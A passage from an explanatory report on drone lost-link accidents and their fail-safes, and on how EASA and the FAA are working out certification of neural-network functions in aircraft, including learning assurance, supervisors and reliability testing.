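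In May 2017, a US Air Force crew cut the link to an MQ-9A, the military version of the same aircraft, this time while following their emergency procedure. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* explains that one crew flew the mission by satellite before handing the aircraft to a second crew at the airfield for landing. The second crew had to replace the stored emergency route with one suited to their location. The pilot sent the new route and a message briefly showed that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never stored it. The crew then switched off the aircraft's satellite modem. They could have left it on until after landing, but crews commonly switched it off early to get ahead on their checklists.

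While the aircraft was on final approach, another MQ-9A, parked and transmitting at high power, drowned out the aircraft's signal, so the crew could no longer see what it was doing. About a minute later they stopped transmitting to it, which started the emergency route. The aircraft followed the first crew's old route instead of the new one. It turned off its own transmitters and flew away from the runway towards a series of waypoints, without enough fuel to reach them all. Neither crew could contact it, and it crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the signal failed.

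The investigators named the interference and the failed upload as the causes. They also blamed the habits of switching off the modem early and leaving old waypoints in the route before a handover. The autopilot had carried out its instructions correctly. The weak point was the procedure, which let a crew believe, without confirmation from the aircraft, that they had replaced those instructions.

### Aircraft that flew the wrong way

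On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it veered northwest. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it was supposed to land. The helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington. CBS News's *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who said it was still about 40 miles from the city.

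The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about 30 minutes according to a New York Times story quoted by IEEE Spectrum. They then landed the helicopter safely. Its radio was evidently working when the second station reached it, so the original fault may have been on the ground.

The Navy attributed the wrong course to a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action played a part. The Navy restricted the fleet's flights and changed the software. Its statements to the press show that an explicit lost-link rule can fail the first time it is needed, but they don't explain the anomaly, so it is hard to judge whether better testing would have found it.

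In a worse case the year before, on 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing leaked documents, adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, that repeated attempts to regain control had failed, and that an F-15E fighter hit it with a missile. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

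Neither account explains why the link failed or what the Reaper's stored instructions were. The Reaper may have had a bad route, or been unable to follow a good one. The incident is therefore little help in designing a fail-safe, though it shows that the Air Force had no less destructive way to stop an aircraft that was not responding to its operators.

### A kill switch that failed silently

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg electric quadcopter, a scale model of a planned racing aircraft. Its makers were demonstrating it at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on 4 July 2019 when the pilot lost control 65 seconds after take-off. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB, the aircraft responded to a lost signal by levelling itself and keeping each motor's throttle where it was.

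The aircraft had just begun a climbing turn, so the frozen throttle carried it upwards for more than four minutes. It had no satellite positioning or return function. It reached about 8,000 feet, at a point where airliners circle while waiting to land at Gatwick. Its battery then ran down and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. The AAIB calculated that it hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy, and noted that a blunt object with about 140 joules could kill someone.

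The only backup was a remote kill switch, which a crew member operated by typing a command on a laptop. The crew member tried it as soon as the pilot reported the loss of control, but nothing happened. The switch had its own battery and radio frequency, and it had passed a check before take-off. But it could only receive commands, so nobody could tell during the flight whether it was still in contact. The team had tested the range of the flight controls across the display area but not the range of the kill switch.

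The kill switch was also less separate from the flight controller than it appeared, because the two shared a box. The team had moved that box from another aircraft after a hard landing the day before, and vibration or that landing could have damaged both devices. The AAIB could not establish what went wrong, because the crash had wrecked the electronics and the aircraft carried no flight recorder. The company, after its own investigation, blamed a radio frequency conflict.

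The designers had wired the kill switch so that the motors kept running if it lost power. This protected the aircraft from a needless crash but also meant that a dead switch went unnoticed. The AAIB considered it more acceptable here for the motors to stop if the switch lost power, because the display area was meant to be free of people. It also wrote that cutting the motors automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer. The company had chosen to let the aircraft fly on while the crew moved people away and tried to reconnect, which made sense only if the kill switch was certain to work.

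The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the UK regulator set a minimum standard for safety systems on drones of this kind and review radio surveys wherever such a system depends on a radio link. It also asked for data recorders, which would have helped explain this crash.

### A link that carried false commands

A radio link that still works can be more dangerous than one that has dropped. On 17 March 2025, a Velos V3, an uncrewed helicopter with a maximum weight of 25 kg, crashed during a training flight in south Wales. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), a newsletter from the confidential reporting scheme CHIRP, reprints the AAIB's report. The operator had just fitted a transponder with a nominal power of 250 watts to broadcast the aircraft's position. In tests that day, both the main and backup command links had problems. The team replaced a broken antenna boom, moved the transponder,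 turned off some nearby network repeaters and took the SIM cards out of the backup link, and the problems seemed to go away.

During the flight, the radio fail-safe triggered briefly and cleared itself three times. After the third time, the helicopter switched to its return mode, flew to a preset point and began to land. The pilot changed it back to automatic flight to finish the planned route. In quick succession, the helicopter changed mode without a command, reported several errors, changed mode again and dropped to the ground, where its battery caught fire.

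The manufacturer then found in tests that when the radio modem loses its connection, the control values freeze until the connection returns. In the accident, the values had changed, and not in the same way on every channel, so the AAIB concluded that interference had probably corrupted the commands without cutting the link completely. The likely source was the transponder, which the operator has replaced with a 20-watt model.

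A fail-safe that triggers only when the signal is lost does not protect against false commands. The three short alarms warned that something was wrong with the radio. The pilot might have saved the helicopter by letting it land, but the AAIB's account does not establish this, because the corruption began so soon after he intervened that it might have interrupted the landing too.

### How often links fail, and what the files leave out

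None of these investigations gives a rate of link loss per flight hour, or the share of lost links that end in a normal recovery. Calculating these figures would require counts of all flight hours and all lost links, including the harmless ones. Investigators start with a crash or a serious incident, so their files don't contain those counts.

According to the Nogales file, the Predator had accumulated 1,217 flight hours, and the air traffic controller expected it to fly the same course back to base as it had in "several other lost-link events". If "several" means three, it had lost its link about once every 400 hours. The next loss ended in a crash, but only after the engine had stopped. We know about the earlier losses only because this crash led the NTSB to interview the controller.

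This selection effect can be very large. If a fraction *p* of all lost links end in a crash, and people report a share *a* of the crashes and a share *b* of the normal recoveries, then

share of crashes among reported cases = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

As a made-up example, if 1,000 lost links led to five crashes, and every crash but only one recovery in a hundred was reported, the files would hold five crashes and about ten recoveries. A reader would conclude that a third of lost links end in a crash, when the true figure is one in 200. Crashes will be overrepresented in the files whenever they are much more likely to be reported than recoveries.

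In an anonymous report to CHIRP, a drone owner filming fireworks said he forgot that his drone was hovering nearby and switched off its controller. About 15 minutes later the drone came down in the road and apparently clipped a parked car. He had expected it to return home. CHIRP suggests that its lost-link setting was "hover", and that it landed where it was when the battery ran low. The drone was undamaged, and there would have been no record of the event if he hadn't reported it.

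Accident files can overstate the danger of each lost link, but they can also understate how many drones crash, because crashes of small drones go unreported. The AAIB cites a survey published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in 2019, in which 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. If the same share of the 106,000 operators registered in August 2020 had lost one, that would be about 28,000 operators, far more cases than any investigator has examined.

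The share of accidents to which link loss contributed is just as hard to determine. The survey attributed 51% of the missing drones to battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure, without separating the three. In one of the AAIB's monthly bulletins, five of seven drone investigations involved a loss of control that led to a crash or a fly-away, but a drone can go out of control while its radio link is still working.

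When a report mentions a lost link, the link may have failed because the aircraft was already in trouble. The US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the loss of an MQ-9 in Nevada in December 2012 found that the aircraft stalled because its crew had not recognised that the engine was in reverse thrust. It hit the ground after the link dropped. In June 2015, according to the US Air Force, a fuel leak on an MQ-1B Predator started a fire that damaged the data link and the flight controls. Counting such cases as link-loss accidents would attribute crashes to the radio that would have happened anyway.

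In other cases, nothing is known about what happened after the aircraft lost its link. An MQ-1B was flying normally at 13,000 feet in September 2017 when it lost its link permanently. The US Air Force had not found the wreckage by the end of its investigation. The US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a similar disappearance in May 2009. Most published cases involve large military aircraft, partly because losing one costs millions of dollars and leads to a formal investigation.

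In 2007 the NTSB asked the FAA to require all operators of uncrewed aircraft to report, within 30 days, every incident and malfunction that affects safety. These reports would cover many of the recoveries missing from the record, but calculating a rate would still require the same operators' flight hours.

### Why the fail-safes did not work

The known reasons fall into five groups, and some cases belong to more than one. The table's sixth row lists the cases with no known reason. The cases are too few and too unusual to show how common each group is.

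| What went wrong with the fail-safe | Case | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Airspeeder, 2019 | The aircraft held its last throttle setting and climbed away |
| Wrongly programmed | Fire Scout, 2010 | Software let it leave its programmed procedure |
| Based on bad data | MQ-9A, 2017 | It followed an outdated route |
| Disabled by the same fault | Predator B, 2006; MQ-1B, 2015 | The engine failure also removed the backup link; the fire damaged the link and the flight controls |
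| Defeated by crew action | Predator B, 2006; MQ-9A, 2017 | The crew shut off the fuel, then the link; the crew switched off the satellite modem |
| Not established | Reaper, 2009; MQ-1B, 2017 | The published accounts do not explain it |

The table excludes the Velos because its link never failed completely. The forgotten drone is also excluded, because its fail-safe probably did what the owner had set it to do.

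Bad data can also come from a sensor. The AAIB mentions a DJI Matrice 600 that switched to manual flight because of a compass error. By the time the pilot realised that it was not responding to the return command, it was out of sight, and it drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house. The command link did not cause this accident, but a lost-link return that needed the same compass would have failed in the same way.

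### What better decisions on board could have changed

The 2017 MQ-9A accident is the clearest case in which onboard software could have saved the aircraft. Software that compared the remaining fuel with the length of the route would have found that the aircraft could not complete it. The aircraft could then have skipped the remaining waypoints and circled near the airfield with its transmitter on, waiting for a crew to reconnect. Software can do this with arithmetic and a few written rules, without a learned controller.

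Written rules could also have helped the Predator near Nogales, but they would have needed more authority. To restart the engine, the software would have had to open a fuel valve that the pilot appeared to have closed deliberately. A pilot might close that valve because the engine is on fire, and in that case an automatic restart would make things worse. A rule could allow a restart only if no sensor indicated a fire and the shutdown had come within seconds of a change of console. Engineers can easily write that rule once they know about the accident, but they are less likely to have thought of it beforehand. A learned controller would have had the same difficulty unless its training included something similar.

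Better decision-making would have done little for the Airspeeder without better equipment, because the aircraft could not determine its position. But the simplest rule, to stop the motors when the link failed, would probably have brought it down inside the display area. The aircraft levelled itself as designed, which suggests that its flight controller was still running and could have stopped the motors.

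The Fire Scout already had a suitable plan, but a software fault stopped the helicopter from following it. A more capable planner would not have helped if the same fault had stopped the helicopter from following its decisions. A separate monitor with its own position sensor and a map of the restricted zone might have caught the error, much as a deterministic supervisor checks a learned controller.

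In the Velos accident, the false commands exceeded the range the control unit normally sends. An onboard check could therefore have rejected some of them and held the aircraft steady or landed it. The AAIB did not propose such a check, and it would have worked only if the interference had not harmed the flight computer itself.

No decision could have saved the MQ-1B that caught fire, because its controls no longer worked. An electrical failure leaves more time. The US Air Force describes an MQ-9A whose crew regained a lost link and found that the generator had failed. By the time the landing crew took over, the battery was too low for a safe approach, so they deliberately crashed the aircraft in the mountains. If the aircraft had headed for the airfield on its own when the generator failed, it might have arrived with enough power to land, depending on the distance.

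In the accidents whose cause is known, the aircraft mostly needed correct instructions, a simple check or working hardware. None of these accidents depended on recognising something in a camera image. That is only weak evidence against learned software, because none involved a close encounter with another aircraft, where such software would be most useful. Near Nogales, the controller had kept other traffic away by blocking the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. The decision that came closest to needing a learned system was where the Predator should come down in the dark. The NTSB's solution was to plan a safe crash zone in advance, which would have been enough if the aircraft could glide that far.

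## How aircraft certification treats learned functions

Investigators discovered the faults in these accidents only after an aircraft had crashed or flown off on its own. Certification is meant to find such faults before an aircraft enters service. For software, regulators rely mainly on evidence of how engineers developed and checked the program. Neural networks don't fit that approach, and regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out what evidence to accept instead.

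### Requirements, code and tests

Manufacturers of large aircraft usually follow ARP4754B when developing the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C when developing the software. Both standards rely on the chain of requirements described earlier, which ends in requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that helps steer an aircraft after touchdown. Cameras film the runway, and software estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The flight management system uses both estimates to steer. Losing this steering, or steering wrongly, could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume level A. Most of them work for GE Aerospace. The FAA sponsored the work, but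 the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

Suppose engineers wrote this function by hand. The system requirement might be to measure the angle to within one degree. A software requirement would then be to find the painted centreline in the image. The detailed steps under that requirement would be to compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels, fit a straight line through the edges, and convert its slope to an angle. Testers would feed in images for which they knew the correct angle.

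A reviewer can follow these links from requirements to code and back. A requirement with no code has not been implemented, and the manufacturer has to justify or remove any code that has no requirement.

DO-178C also requires testers to measure how much of the code their tests have run. If the program contains a special case for images with no visible line, and no test image triggers it, the measurement will show the gap, and somebody has to write another test or explain why the code is there. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself.

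### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Paul and colleagues wrote requirements for the learned version too. The top-level requirement is that the system must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. The next gives this task to the neural network whenever it receives an image that has passed an input filter. The lowest-level requirement is that the training data must include every known variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the output, whereas the written program would have pixel comparisons and line fitting at this level.

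A reviewer can't tell from this list what any weight should be. The network has 128 inputs, three layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and two outputs, which makes about 2,300 weights and offsets. They would fit on a few printed pages, but a reviewer couldn't tell by reading them whether they were right.

The list requires the angle but not the distance from the centreline, which the network also computes, and it sets no limit on the error in either. These are illustrative requirements for a research project, but anyone who reads them can spot the omissions, whereas nobody could find a similar omission by reading the network's weights.

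Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because full coverage reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input passes through all the neurons, so one test image can produce 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and processing a single image runs all of it.

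The network on the aircraft also differs slightly from the one engineers trained. Engineers train the network on powerful computers, using software unsuitable for aircraft, and then convert it to run on a small certified processor, which may round numbers differently. Most of the resulting changes are harmless, but engineers have to check them.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. This is often true, but it isn't a safe assumption, because the worst sXu network gave unstable advice.

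Regulators and researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing links:

| Route | Main evidence | Assurance level of the learned part so far |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Controlled data and training, and tests within stated operating conditions | C or lower |
| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | A documented process from data collection to the installed network | C and D in the first release |
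| FAA issue papers | Measured properties of the finished network, agreed for each project | D in the best-documented project |
| Overarching Properties | A structured argument that the product has three properties | Research only; Paul and colleagues assume A |

### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

EASA's approach is to check what data the network learned from and how well it learned, since nobody can check the reasoning behind each weight. The agency defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise (perform adequately on inputs that were not in its training data) and tolerate noise and small disturbances.

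Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. One V covers collecting data, training the network and verifying it on separate data. The other covers installing the network on the aircraft's hardware and verifying that it still behaves as it did after training. The Swiss company Daedalean took a neural network for runway landing guidance through this process in a research project for the FAA and analysed its performance in flight tests.

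Developers must also state the conditions in which the network is meant to work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the runway function, these might include aircraft type, camera positions, speed range, light, weather and the state of the painted lines. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of EASA's newest guidance, the agency regards this description as a "proxy" for traceability. Even if an engineer can't trace an output to a rule, they can show that it occurred within the declared conditions.

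The runway data show why the choice of conditions matters. Researchers had trained five networks on images from different times of day and kinds of weather, and Paul and colleagues report how each performed on all of them. The score is a squared error, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on overcast | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
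| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error was about 45 times as large at night. Training a network on all the conditions removed most of that difference, but its error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. A developer could exclude night landings from the operational design domain or collect better night images. The score doesn't show which is necessary, because it combines errors in distance with errors in angle. A certifier would need to know how many metres from the centreline the aircraft could end up.

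All of these images came from a camera on the right wing of one simulated aircraft on one simulated runway. The proposed system also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. Under learning assurance, the developer would have to gather data from those cameras, other runways, and real aircraft.

EASA also wants developers to put a number on how well a network generalises. A standard statistical bound gives an idea of what that involves. If *n* test images are independent and come from the same conditions as real landings, then with 95% confidence

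true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 / (2*n*))

With the combined network's 26,396 test images, the last term is 0.0075. If 1% of the test images produced an unacceptable estimate, the true rate could be as high as 1.75%. If none did, the sharper 3/*n* rule used earlier for flight hours would limit the true rate to about one image in 8,800. Neither limit holds for this test set, because images taken a second apart on the same runway are not independent.

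Stated conditions also don't fully describe what a camera sees. Light, rain and speed can all be within their declared ranges while tyre marks and a wet surface produce an image unlike any in the training data. Paul and colleagues expect the range of possible conditions to be unbounded in practice, so there may always be an acceptable image that a network gets wrong.

EASA therefore limits what manufacturers may attempt for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially reject any learned component that includes software or hardware at level A or B, and will accept only networks that developers trained offline on labelled examples. The level A runway function would not qualify, however good its data were.

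EASA set out most of this approach in its Concept Paper. It states in Issue 02, from March 2024, that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but it can apply the paper to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. By 2023, according to its roadmap, EASA was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that existing rules don't cover.

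### How much authority the software has

EASA also sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without a person. These AI levels differ from the design assurance levels A to E, which are based on how much harm a failure could do. The table's descriptions come from a paper EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
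| 0 | Software gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Background analysis of sensor data |
| 1 | Software helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | Recommending a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Software decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Runway alignment that a pilot can override |
| 3 | Software operates with little or no human intervention | Runway alignment with nobody to override it |

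A function's assurance level does not necessarily rise with its AI level. Paul and colleagues assign level A to the runway function whether or not a pilot can override it, because a failure could be catastrophic either way. The crew of Qantas flight 72 could also override their aircraft in principle, but not in the seconds when they needed to.

Issue 02 covered only AI levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds level 3 and extends the framework to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Several of the simulated drone controllers described earlier used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error without labelled examples, so the earlier guidance did not cover them. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

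*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* divides level 3 into 3A, where a person watches from a distance and can step in when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where no person is involved. A drone with a learned avoidance function and a remote pilot on call would be at 3A while its command link worked. If the link dropped, the pilot could neither receive the alert nor respond, so the drone would in practice be at 3B. A manufacturer seeking approval for 3A would therefore also need evidence covering 3B.

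For these cases, the essay describes two kinds of oversight in the new guidance. In "remote oversight", a person responds to alerts, so it fails if the link is lost. In "delegated oversight", an independent system operates during the flight and does what a watchful person would have done. This resembles the supervisors described earlier, but a system that has to notice whatever an attentive pilot would notice may need learned perception of its own, and would then need the same assurance as the network it monitors. The essay gives no detail on what the oversight system should do after it finds a fault.

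In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For a drone, the obvious abnormal condition is losing the radio link.

The agency also reports that it has surveyed aviation professionals on ethics and AI, but gives no sample size or results. Such a survey could show which uses pilots and controllers would accept, but not whether those uses are safe.

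### From guidance to rules

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but the agency is turning them into rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* outlines this work, which starts with a general framework for AI in aviation, followed by material on how to comply with it. EASA then plans to adapt the rules for each field, including airworthiness and drones.

NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, belongs to the general part and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It was the only formal rule proposal EASA listed among its recent work for the September 2026 conference, and the list included no follow-up for particular kinds of aircraft. Drone manufacturers can therefore see the general direction of the rules, but not yet what they will require of a drone.

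### The joint standard

Regulators would normally rather accept an industry standard than write all the technical detail themselves. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, for example, so a manufacturer can prepare one set of evidence for both. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been drafting the equivalent for machine learning, ARP6983, which is called ED-324 in Europe.

The draft adds a layer between the system standards and the software standards. It treats a network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, and sets out how to specify that unit, manage its data, train it and verify it. The existing standards cover the code and hardware that run it. Meeting those standards cannot show that the installed network still matches the trained one, so engineers have to check this after putting the parts together.

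Bezzecchi and colleagues said the first release, which covers only levels C and D, was scheduled for mid-2026. The committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B, the levels normally assigned to flight-critical functions of large aircraft.

EASA mainly worried about whether the standard would be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA had the more fundamental objection that the draft placed too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network.

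A certifier needs evidence about both the development process and the finished network, and the two sides disagree about which should carry more weight. A careful process can still produce a bad network, because nobody knows in advance what training will produce. A team could document every image, follow every procedure and end up with a network that had learned to follow the edge of the tarmac instead of the painted line. Tests of the finished network might reveal this, but only if they included a runway where the two diverge, and deciding which runways to include is a question about data and process.

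### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap, which it planned to revise as the technology developed, explains how approval would differ for learned and learning systems. A manufacturer may retrain a frozen network on data collected in service, but the FAA would treat the result as a new version that needs its own safety assurance. For a system that keeps learning in flight, nobody could approve each version in advance, so the learning process itself would have to be safe.

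An airliner manufacturer would have to repeat the assurance work each time it retrained a network, which limits how often it could update one in practice. The X-62A team could retrain its software overnight because a safety pilot and automatic limits protected the aircraft.

When existing guidance doesn't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins wanted to use a compact neural network to replace the heavy computation in an algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on how Collins could show that the network complies with the regulations.

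The agreement is a narrow precedent. It settles what evidence Collins must supply but does not approve an installed product. The function is also level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Bad advice from the runway network, however, could put the aircraft off the runway before anyone had time to reject it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties it wants applicants to measure. They include how closely the outputs match the correct answers, how large the error is likely to be in use, how confident the applicant can be in that estimate, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The agency also asks how the network behaves outside its intended conditions, and how sensitive it is:

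sensitivity = change in output / change in input

If the runway image became 1% brighter, a 2-centimetre shift in the estimated position would be of no concern, but a 2-metre shift would make the network unusable, however good its average score. A developer can calculate the shift for each test image and, for a network as small as this one, may be able to prove a limit on it for a whole range of images.

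### The runway function and the Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general alternative called the Overarching Properties. A manufacturer would argue that its product has three properties, and could choose the evidence for each:

- **Intent:** the stated requirements fully capture what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
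- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues had already applied the method to a level D function and chose the runway case as a harder test. The missing distance requirement would be a failure of intent. Correctness involves the kind of testing already described, but the data used to approve the network must be separate from the data used to develop it. Otherwise the developers might unintentionally tune the network to pass. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this would not matter if the approval data covered the operating conditions completely.

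Innocuity is the hardest property to show. A reviewer can search a written program for code that doesn't trace to a requirement, but can't single out parts of a network as unnecessary. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list every way the network component could contribute to an accident, and to address each one with a requirement on that component or on the equipment that receives its output. If every harmful behaviour has a countermeasure, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

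This reasoning is valid only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world. The FAA's warning that a network's failures may not be identifiable applies fully here, so the method replaces the problem of checking the weights with the problem of showing that the list is complete.

The runway design also shows how much the argument relies on other equipment. It has three cameras, each with its own network, and an input filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The filter can prevent a wrong estimate, but then there is no estimate. If low sun or fog made all three channels reject their images, the aircraft would lose its steering data, a loss that Paul and colleagues also class as catastrophic.

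The downstream flight management system must announce a failure if all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule is incomplete without a cycle rate, which determines how far the aircraft could drift before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the researchers captured their training images, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s and pointing 2 degrees away from the centreline would drift about 17 metres sideways over ten cycles. At ten cycles a second, it would drift less than 2 metres.

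It also misses cases where the channels agree on a wrong answer. Three networks trained on the same images could all mistake a strip of repaired tarmac for the centreline. In the version without a pilot, an announcement helps only if the aircraft has another way to steer. A level A design would need a backup that finds the runway by different means.

Paul and colleagues specify what a manufacturer must show but deliberately leave open how to show it and what would be sufficient. Their work provides a clear structure for an argument about a level A network but not the evidence needed to complete it, so it can't be cited as proof that such a network is certifiable.

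### How much credit a supervisor earns

A deterministic supervisor is the obvious backup for a learned function, and the conventional rules allow somewhat lower assurance for a function that has an independent backup. Under ARP4754, if a catastrophic accident would require two independent parts to fail, the manufacturer can develop one to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. The drone standard F3269 requires no particular assurance level for the supervised function.

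For the runway function, the supervisor could use satellite navigation and inertial sensors, as in Collins's taxiing demonstration, and stop the aircraft if the estimates diverged. If the supervisor were level A and demonstrably independent, the network might need only level C, the highest level it can have under EASA's initial policy and the first release of the joint standard. This division of work therefore looks like the most practical near-term way to bring a learned function into a critical system.

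Manufacturers can't count on getting this credit, however. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, and that the FAA allowed none for the Collins network on those grounds either. A manufacturer might still get the credit by proving that the supervisor is independent, but the paper describes no project that has done so. Independence would also be harder to prove for a drone that has to find silent aircraft than for an aircraft on a runway.

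In connection with a 2020 report, the aerospace research cooperative AVSI asked whether simplex monitors could work for all machine-learning applications, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they could not. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report released in June 2026, examines run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how an aircraft responds when something goes wrong). The report, based on work that ended in September 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring, so it does not treat today's supervisors as a complete answer.

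According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would also give credit to a system that makes flying safer overall, letting it qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system could do by failing, without counting the accidents it prevents. An avoidance function that detected aircraft that a pilot would miss could benefit from the change. The essay adds that the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so the runway function would not qualify. A function whose failure was one class less severe might drop from level B to level C, if EASA's other limits allowed it.

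### What manufacturers have chosen to certify

Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have certified a neural network for a flight-critical function on a large aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025, but the agency's policy would have kept those below level B. When EASA described its AI work in September 2026, it listed guidance, rule proposals and research, but no approved product.

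The ACAS X collision-avoidance logic is an exception only under a broad definition of machine learning. The FAA's roadmap describes it as a set of risk models "developed through machine learning", but it is the readable table described earlier, not a neural network. Although it is a precedent for letting an optimisation program choose the advice, it does not show that regulators will accept a network whose behaviour nobody can look up.

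Collins responded to these limits by deliberately starting with an advisory function. Daedalean and Boeing have worked with EASA on more ambitious examples. Issue 02 includes case studies on Daedalean's visual landing guidance and on an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. Bezzecchi and his co-authors would like helicopters to detect unexpected obstacles and recalculate a safe path, which would be flight-critical in most circumstances. Their employers would benefit from easier approval, but their account of the present limits is unflattering to the technology.

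Other companies are avoiding neural networks. EASA writes in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards are pushing "certain applicants", whom it does not name, towards knowledge-based AI, in which software reasons from facts and rules that people have supplied. This makes the source of a decision easier to inspect. But the software still draws its own inferences, and the rules in a large set can combine in ways their writers did not foresee, so EASA has added these systems to Proposed Issue 03.

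## How the rules for drones replace full verification and govern lost links

Makers of small drones don't have to wait for regulators to agree on how to verify a neural network. Drone rules rely on the fact that a falling delivery drone will usually hit nobody. Some rules limit where and how a drone may fly, so that a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Others accept flight hours without a failure as evidence, whatever software the drone uses.

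The US rule for small drones (Federal Register, 2016) deals with a pilot's loss of control mostly by limiting the flight's area, height and speed and the number of aircraft per pilot. These limits work while the pilot can see the drone, but flights beyond visual line of sight need further safeguards.

### Durability and reliability testing

For some low-risk drones, the FAA replaces most of the usual design evidence with a flight test programme. The FAA (2022) took this approach in the criteria it adopted for the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone it certifies as a "special class" of aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association supported the approach.

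The manufacturer has to verify safety-related software by testing it, track changes and record defects, but doesn't have to trace each line of code to a requirement. The drone then has to complete its test flights without losing control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. A "loss of flight", meaning the drone could not finish a flight as planned, also counts as a failure. The tests have to include the worst combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and temperature.

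The criteria don't set a single number of hours. The FAA settles that with each manufacturer according to the risk of the intended flights. The 3/*T* rule used earlier for flight testing gives what any total can show at 95% confidence:

| Flight hours without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures this would allow in 100,000 fleet hours |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 1,000 |
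| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours | 0.0001 |

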